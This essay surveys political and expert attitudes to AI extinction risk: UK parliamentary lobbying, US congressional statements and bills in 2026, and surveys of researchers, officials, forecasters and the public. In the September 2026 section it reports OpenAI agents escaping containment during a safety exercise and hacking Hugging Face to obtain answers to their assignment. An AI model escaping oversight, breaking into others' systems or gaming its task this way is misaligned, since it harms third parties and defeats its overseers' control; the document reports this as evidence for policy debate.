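Summits show what a few leaders are willing to say, but there is less evidence about ordinary legislators. The best British evidence comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings that ControlAI policy adviser Leticia García Martínez held with more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were from the House of Commons, about as many were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

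She estimates that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, and had mostly used tools like ChatGPT for simple tasks such as getting help with a speech. One staff member thought it was useful only for chicken recipes. She blames a lack of capacity more than a lack of interest. A member of the Commons typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff at all.

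About a third of the people she met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly. Opening with the claim that AI could kill everyone tended to put the burden of proof on her, so she showed them the list of signatories to the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. Parliamentarians scanned the names and sometimes remarked on Bill Gates. She could also quote Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic".

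These figures come from a campaigner reporting on her own work. She judged familiarity in meetings she had arranged to persuade people, rather than with a questionnaire. She had also begun by looking for parliamentarians interested in AI, so those who agreed to meet her were probably better informed than their colleagues and more willing to sign.

By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to a forum user called lgonza and a co-author. They also report that nearly half of the politicians who were briefed and had not already supported the cause went on to sign. They compare the campaign with eight other British campaigns and argue that donors should give ControlAI more money. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they declare as a possible conflict of interest.

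Comparison with the People's Pledge makes ControlAI's recruitment of parliamentarians look fast. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on European Union membership, won the support of 87 members of the Commons in about a year, but it had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and a popular cause. ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts and a subject that few politicians had heard of.

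The 93 signatories at Westminster are still a small share of Parliament, between 6 and 7 percent of the members of both houses. The 8.9 percent that lgonza and the co-author give for all parliamentarians is too high, apparently because they divided all 125 signatories by the number of members at Westminster alone.

The signers begin the statement by reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They themselves say only that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should deliver on its promise of binding regulation. A parliamentarian could sign the statement while doubting that AI will kill anyone. Unlike the signers of the 2023 statement, however, they call for a law.

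Some signatories have also proposed legislation. In March 2026 a cross-party group led by the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's help. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency that threatened severe, large-scale harm. The House of Lords has also held two debates on superintelligence and extinction.

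Ministers had meanwhile shown great interest in AI as an industry. Government records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and others who favour the technology, and about one with ControlAI. lgonza and the co-author concede that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. But the records do show that how often a government discusses AI would be a very poor measure of how often it discusses extinction.

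### Scoring every member of Congress

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, tried to score every member of the US Congress on their public statements about AI. The project cost a few hundred dollars and used two AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements, and GPT-4o scored them on three scales: how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work; how worried the member was about a threat to all of humanity; and how much the member thought about competition with China.

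About 20 of the 535 voting members of Congress, or 3.7 percent, took AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotation about AI from 151 members. Among the 384 who had said something substantial, the share was 5.2 percent. The lower figure better measures how much Congress says about the subject because it includes the silent members, and silence is what critics complain about.

Both figures overstate concern about extinction. The post names 21 members and describes seven of them as mainly or only worried about losing an AI race to China. The remaining 14 are 2.6 percent of Congress, and the post qualifies its descriptions of several of them. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, worried more about jobs and spiritual harm than about survival. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, talked about people using AI to create pandemics.

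The three best-informed members on the list were all House Democrats with some technical training. Bill Foster is a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75. Beyer argued that Congress couldn't ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI would end humanity.

The author calls the scores noisy, though a check of the quotations found only one minor mistake. One reader raised the more serious objection that a politician can say "I am concerned" and then vote against every bill on the subject. A politician may also be worried but see no advantage in saying so.

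Members of Congress can also raise the subject and go largely unnoticed. In 2007 the Democratic congressman Brad Sherman warned in a speech that engineered intelligence might prove more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. Some people who had worked on AI risk for years learned of the speech only after he recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a hearing. Politicians had therefore not ignored the subject entirely, although one speech does not amount to much attention.

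### Congress in September 2026

The January scores were out of date within the year. In July, more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the attack on 3 September when he announced a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. On the same day, OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president said might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

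Five days later a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had worked there for only four months, but he gave up his equity in the company to speak, so his warning cost him more than a signature would have. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent.

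Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action that week. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quoted the Democratic senator Mark Kelly as saying that Washington needed to "wake up", and noted that the Republican senator Ted Cruz had talked about regulating catastrophic risks on a daytime television show. According to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Coxon's resignation was also the main reason that Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, began a new round of talks on a bipartisan safety bill.

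Other leaders rejected the warning. Donald Trump said he had no such concerns, and soon afterwards called the issue a "hoax" on social media. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought fears of extinction were overstated. Johnson said companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who present such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

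Leaders who call the danger exaggerated have at least heard the argument and stated a view. Johnson has thought about AI and extinction, though he may not have given it enough thought. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that Tuesday. Common Dreams quoted a think-tank director as saying that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings planned for the next four months and that its top priority was a bill on college sports.

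Members of both houses made proposals. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch". The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control, and pressed their leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) described in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Other senators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

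However, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the bills to advance. The House had only a few working days left before the November elections. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September.

Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar published the details of their bill on 23 September. It would ban any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. The Associated Press, in *It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"* (2026),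 considered the bill unlikely to pass. The bill's definition of superintelligence explicitly describes an existential catastrophe, which few bills in any country have done.

### Which of these words bind anyone

On 29 September Trump brought the heads of the technology companies to the White House to sign a voluntary framework for regulating themselves (Leong 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

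On the same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Searching American government documents for "super intelligence" will no longer be a good way to measure concern, because after September 2026 the term will appear in a great many documents, most of them about ordinary software.

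The administration has since done more than its language in September suggested it would. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) reports that the administration has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also says that a Senate bill requiring government approval before companies release advanced models would, in effect, formalize what the administration already does. Counting Trump's statements about extinction would not capture these actions, though they may be motivated more by concern about cyberattacks than about human survival.

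The table separates measures that are in force from those that were only promises or proposals by early December 2026.

| Measure | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (US, 2022) | Officials must assess catastrophic risks and plan for them | Law |
| AI Act (EU) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks" | Law; these duties began in August 2025 |
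| Senate Bill 53 (California, 2025) | Large developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents | Law |
| Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 (California, 2026) | A state agency must designate bodies to assess new models, and register AI auditors | Law, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Companies police themselves | Voluntary |
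| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Not passed |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | A federal regulator that can block dangerous models | Not passed |
| Sobel's amendment (UK) | Emergency power to shut down AI systems | Still awaiting consideration in May 2026 |

The laws in force mostly deal with disasters far smaller than extinction. California's Senate Bill 53 counts an event as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage, whereas one proposed threshold for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths. A law against the smaller disaster may well help prevent the larger one, since both can begin with a company losing control of a model. But passing such a law is not clear evidence that legislators were thinking about human survival.

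The proposals became more specific during the autumn. Lori Trahan's original bill, written with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have had large developers publish safety frameworks and blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Her revised FRONTIER bill leaves stronger state laws in place and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR bill, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would also let the government block such models. The SAFE bill, a draft with one Republican sponsor, goes furthest: it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast they increase their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. But most of the draft's provisions would not apply until 18 months after it passed.

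The January analysis described the Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin as concerned mostly with the race against China. By December she was calling for a pause on AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Moran, Beyer and a third congressman, George Whitesides, were starting the first caucus in Congress devoted to the safety of advanced AI. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and many had already promised to take up the subject then. Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving the House, doubts that Congress will "bite the hand that feeds it", because technology companies fund campaigns.

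### Beijing, Shenzhen and London

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It said that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. The essay is not law, but its publication shows officials that they can safely raise the subject, which matters more in a one-party state than in a country where any politician can say what Sanders says.

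Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans to take part in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed to about as much in November 2024, when the White House published their shared view that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

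On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British law on AI, but according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. He shares much of the concern of those who signed ControlAI's statement, but Britain does not yet have the binding regulation they asked for.

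### Nuclear and biological weapons

Politicians now talk more about extinction from AI than from nuclear war, if Evans is right about how hard it became to rouse policymakers about nuclear war. But more binding rules cover nuclear weapons than AI. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 stopped most countries from testing nuclear weapons above ground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed nearly every state without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and international inspectors check those states' nuclear material.

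These rules need continued attention but have been getting less of it. In January 2022, the five recognised nuclear powers jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and soon began to hint at using nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

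Biological weapons get fewer speeches than either nuclear weapons or AI. The United States gave up its own programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries. Bill Joy, the computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, cited this as a reason for hope in an essay that Muehlhauser quotes in *Elites and AI*. A treaty banning the weapons worldwide followed in 1972, but it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built a vast weapons programme after signing it. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics in response to COVID-19, which was a global disaster but came nowhere near ending humanity.

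This history is a reason for some patience in judging Congress on AI. Slotkin wants a joint committee on AI modelled on the one that Congress created for atomic energy in 1946, a year after Hiroshima. But the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers. Congress has had about three months to act since Coxon resigned. Nuclear weapons were also easier to control in one respect, because governments owned all of them, whereas private companies build the leading AI models.

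### How the argument for hope has fared

Visible warnings about AI have come, as the argument for hope assumed they would. AI companies have said publicly since 2023 that their products might cause extinction, and by the summer of 2026 their agents were breaking into other firms' systems. Muehlhauser had thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that no such warnings would come. A sudden jump in capability could still surprise governments despite these warnings.

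The Hugging Face attack in July was the clearest sign so far that developers could lose control of their systems, and it helped to prompt Sanders's bill. Dozens of members spoke up only in September, after an insider resigned and told them what the danger was. Visible signals seem to have moved legislators mainly when someone they found credible explained them. García Martínez found the same in Britain, where a list of famous signatories moved legislators more than an argument did. This fits the suggestion that leaders would follow simple rules such as trusting Nobel laureates, but it also means that they can be slow to react until someone they find credible speaks.

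Elites have responded, but late and unevenly. Sinick expected elites to change their outlook well before human-level AI was imminent, but the rush in Congress came a few days after OpenAI's president suggested that his company might already have built it. Even if "dozens" of members meant a hundred, they would be less than a fifth of Congress. Christiano's forecast that governments would grow more concerned as the technology approached has been more accurate. So has Dai's forecast of a last-minute scramble to slow AI down, though nobody can yet check his guess that the scramble would come too late.

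The premise that the safety measures will be enough has the least support. The United States has no federal law that lets officials stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model, and most provisions of the strongest draft would not take effect for a year and a half. Asteroids, one of the encouraging precedents in 2013, were a much easier case because astronomers could count the large ones and no company or country stood to gain from an impact.

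Miller's worry about a race fits the politics of 2026 well. Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would get ahead. Newsweek reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said publicly that he would accept a pause if it were verifiable, truly global and included China, but he thought this unlikely. Salamon's point that nobody profits if everyone dies is now close to what the American and Chinese governments say about keeping AI under human control. Neither Trump nor Xi has explained what their guardrails would forbid.

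## What researchers, officials and the public answer when surveyed

Politicians may express more or less worry about extinction in public than they feel. Anonymous surveys help because nobody loses an election or a job over the answers. But the results depend heavily on how researchers word the questions and on who replies, and most recent surveys cover only AI.

### What worries AI researchers most

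In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers so far. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI to an online archive since 2020. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, placing each answer in up to three.

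O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that only 3.4 percent of the answers mentioned existential risk. Even the most common worry, malicious use, came up in 10.6 percent of answers, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want, came up in 4 percent. Fewer answers mentioned superintelligent or sentient systems, unspecified fears about safety, or human disempowerment. Existential risk, alignment and control, and these smaller categories add up to 12 percent, which is an upper limit because one answer could fall into several categories.

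Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the results correct the media hype about extinction. But Karanam also thought they showed that the language of existential risk had spread from a Silicon Valley niche into the mainstream. About 5 percent of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not think so.

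### What the same profession says when asked for a probability

In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts, a Californian group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question was how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent (quoted in Kestin and Soares, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026), so a minority must have given much higher numbers.

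AI Impacts gave other versions of the question to randomly chosen respondents, including one that limited the period to the next hundred years. The median answer was 10 percent on one version and 5 percent on all the others. Depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

These 2023 figures are now dated. The group ran another round in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Progress has also been faster than the respondents expected. Their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22 years, and AI was doing so within about three.

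The two surveys measure different things, so their results need not contradict each other. An open question shows which worries come to mind first, while a request for a probability shows what people believe once somebody has raised the subject. If a pollster asks homeowners what worries them most about owning a house, many will mention the mortgage or the roof and few will mention fire, yet most insure against fire. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may still name misinformation as the greater worry, because they think AI is certain to spread it.

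The open-ended question is the better measure of attention, because a researcher who never thinks about extinction may still give a probability when asked for one. But the UCL result does not show that researchers dismiss the danger, since nobody asked them whether they did.

A less charitable explanation is that many of the probabilities mean very little. Someone who took seriously a 10 percent chance that everyone will die would hardly be more worried about spam. In AI Impacts' own data, the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts reasonably cites this as proof that worried specialists did not inflate the result, but it also means that people who had barely considered the question gave the same median answer as everyone else. Some respondents may say 5 percent simply to mean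 "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

An experiment on the public strengthens this suspicion. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions about major risks, asked people about extinction using two different wordings. The median estimate was 5 percent with one and 1 in 15 million with the other. In a discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of this effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it was probably smaller among the experts in the institute's forecasting tournament, most of whom already had views on the subject. That is plausible, but many of the researchers who answered AI Impacts had no settled views.

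### Who replied

Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and point out that the organisation focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that its survey had a response rate of 15 percent, compared with 4 percent for UCL's. The UCL team reports a rate of 7.6 percent, but that appears to count everyone who started the survey. The team analysed answers from 4,260 people, 4.3 percent of those it emailed.

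A response rate of 15 percent is still low. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the results, objected that researchers who do not worry about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts had tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Nonresponse probably also lowered the risk estimates somewhat, because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, and those who did reply gave higher estimates.

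Neither survey covers the intellectual elite as a whole. Most people who have written a paper on machine learning have little influence on what educated people think about other subjects. The surveys are good evidence about the views of a profession that knows the technology well and includes a few famous people, such as Hinton and Bengio.

### National security officials

Officials are harder to survey than academics. In Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute says that her organisation had found the national security community very difficult to reach. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed members of that community between 30 April and 15 July 2026, inviting 350 people and getting complete answers from 111. Of these,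 87 percent had worked for the US government. The respondents included former under secretaries, National Security Council staff and retired generals.

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that the median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. Answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent. Of all respondents, 87 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more.

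The think tank misreported this result in its own press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), by stating that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to escape human control. The survey found a median probability of 33 percent, which means that half of the respondents put the chance at 33 percent or higher. Many of them may still have put it below 50 percent.

Most of these officials did not think losing control of AI would end humanity, and a majority put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. They were more worried about lesser disasters, with 26 percent seeing at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Like the researchers in the UCL survey, they worried most about what other people would do with AI. When asked to rank the threats that AI poses to American national security, 72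 percent put deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three, and 39 percent included people gradually ceding their agency to AI.

The think tank has most heavily promoted the finding that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept in exchange for American leadership in AI. That figure covers the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, so 61 percent is about 34 people. Nine of them chose the same range for both answers, so the risk they saw could have been slightly below the risk they would accept. Almost a quarter of all those who answered the question about acceptable risk said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

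These respondents are probably more worried than the average official. The think tank found them through its professional networks, and 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, supported the survey. But the survey closed just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the same people might well give higher figures today.

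The survey also suggests that officials say more in confidence than in public. Of the 42 who answered the questions on cybersecurity, 93 percent favoured mandatory rules to reduce the risks from AI. The Institute for Security and Technology says that this agreement in anonymous answers has not led to broad public calls for regulation. If members of Congress are similar, scoring their public statements, as the LessWrong analysis did in January 2026, will underestimate their concern.

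### People who work on existential risk

The highest estimates come from people who have made existential risk their career. In February 2026, before a small invitation-only summit on the subject, the organisers asked participants how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Among the 59 leaders and researchers who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine put the chance at 70 percent or more.

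Part of this comes from differences in how participants understood "disempowerment". One participant put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose power, which might not make the future bad. Others did not count AI taking charge as disempowerment if human values still shaped the future. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe raises the same difficulty.

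After the results came out, one researcher objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas. The critic said the organisers then recommended essays by prominent supporters of those ideas, polled the guests and presented the answers as what leaders in the field believe. The critic guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30 percent of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the group leaned towards one set of views, but thought many guests had probably answered before reading the essays.

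The complaint was mainly about a different result, that 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, as the recommended essays had argued. But the invitation list affects the risk estimate too. People who think extinction very unlikely seldom spend their careers trying to prevent it, so a gathering of those who do will give high estimates. Even so, the estimate may not be too high for the field as a whole. Another critic suspected that the gathering underrepresented some groups, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and researchers close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who tend to be more worried than the people who came.

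Selection was stronger still at a public event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the talk. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of human power was about 50 percent before the talk and about 70 percent after it. Most of the increase came from people who knew less about the subject. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Part of the difference from AI Impacts' 5 percent comes from the wording, because the Harvard survey told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

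### Superforecasters and domain experts

Forecasting tournaments provide a different kind of evidence because they include people with a known record at prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments on politics and economics. The others were mostly experts on particular risks. All the participants made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another.

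The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent, and of extinction at 6 percent. The median superforecaster put the chances at 9 percent and 1 percent.

AI accounts for much of this gap. Experts saw a 12 percent chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and superforecasters about 2 percent. They were closer on nuclear war, at 8 and 4 percent. Experts therefore considered AI the most likely cause of catastrophe, while superforecasters ranked nuclear war first. Both groups thought natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes were far less likely causes than AI or nuclear war.

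Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of experts. Forty-two percent of them had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters and had presumably heard the arguments before, so their view is unlikely to come from ignorance.

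In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This weakens the case for trusting superforecasters over experts about AI, but it does not show that the experts' 12 percent was right, because someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it will not kill a tenth of humanity.

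Ezra Karger, an economist who helped lead the tournament, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers should track beliefs about existential risk over time, as central banks track inflation expectations. The institute now does something similar with a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

The panel answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026, using the same threshold of 10 percent of humanity. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI improves slowly until 2030 and 10 percent if it improves rapidly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). With rapid improvement, the median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15 percent. Many experts thus thought that AI could become the largest single source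 of catastrophic risk this century. Both AI estimates are below the 12 percent that experts gave in 2022, but the panel has different members, so the difference is not evidence that anyone has become less worried.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The press reports much larger probabilities, often because they refer to smaller disasters. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of leading to "catastrophic outcomes" within five years, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or caused more than 100 billion dollars in losses, an amount a single severe hurricane can cause. Five risks stayed above 10 percent even if governments and companies took practical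 precautions, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists environmental harm and inequality among them.

The Forecasting Research Institute used an even lower threshold in another 2026 question, which covered any AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs 100 billion dollars. The median expert thought there was a 62 percent chance of one by 2050. The same panel put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by that year at 1 to 5 percent, depending on how fast AI improves. The word "catastrophe" could describe either event, so a reader who sees only that word could take either figure as the experts' view.

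### The public

*How important is the end of humanity?*, by the psychologist Matthew Coleman and colleagues, is the most thorough study of what ordinary people think about human extinction. It covers five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent. Participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing it, but thought the chance would have to be about 30 percent before prevention should become the highest priority, and arguments did little to change their minds.

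These respondents believed extinction was fairly likely and still ranked it as one important problem among several, which counts against the idea that elites neglect extinction because they have not heard how likely it is. Their 5 percent figure is as doubtful as the researchers' 5 percent, given how far the public's answers fell when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording of its question.

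When polled about AI, people readily agree that extinction matters. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 percent agreed with the sentence in the *Statement on AI Risk*. Respondents did not have to say what should receive less attention in return.

The table keeps the three kinds of question apart, because a result of one kind cannot confirm or refute a result of another.

| Kind of question | Who answered | Subject | Result |
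|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 3,718 AI researchers, 2024 | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |
| Probability | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | Median 5% |
| Probability | 111 US national security practitioners, 2026 | AI outside human control within ten years | Median 33% |
| Probability | The same practitioners | Extinction caused by AI within 50 years | Most said below 1% |
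| Probability | 59 existential-risk leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Probability | Domain experts, 2022 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Median 6% |
| Probability | Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Median 1% |
| Probability | US public | Extinction from any cause this century | Median 5% |
| Priority | The same US national security practitioners, 2026 | Ceding agency to AI as a threat to national security | 39% put it in their top three |
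| Priority | 1,001 US voters, 2023 | Extinction from AI as a global priority | 70% agreed |
| Priority | 273 Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | Extinction from AI as a global priority | About 40% agreed |
| Priority | Public, US and China | Probability at which extinction should come first | About 30% |

### Are elites less worried than the public?

People who know AI well are much more optimistic about it than the public is. In the UCL survey, 9 percent of researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public in a 2023 British government survey. In the United States, a Pew Research Center study published in 2025 found that about half of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while 15 percent of experts were.

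Experts in the 2026 panel thought an AI disaster more likely than the public did. Members of the public gave a 35 percent chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs 100 billion dollars by 2050, while experts gave 62 percent and superforecasters 70 percent. The public also expects AI to improve more slowly. Asked when AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median member of the public said 2037, the median expert 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

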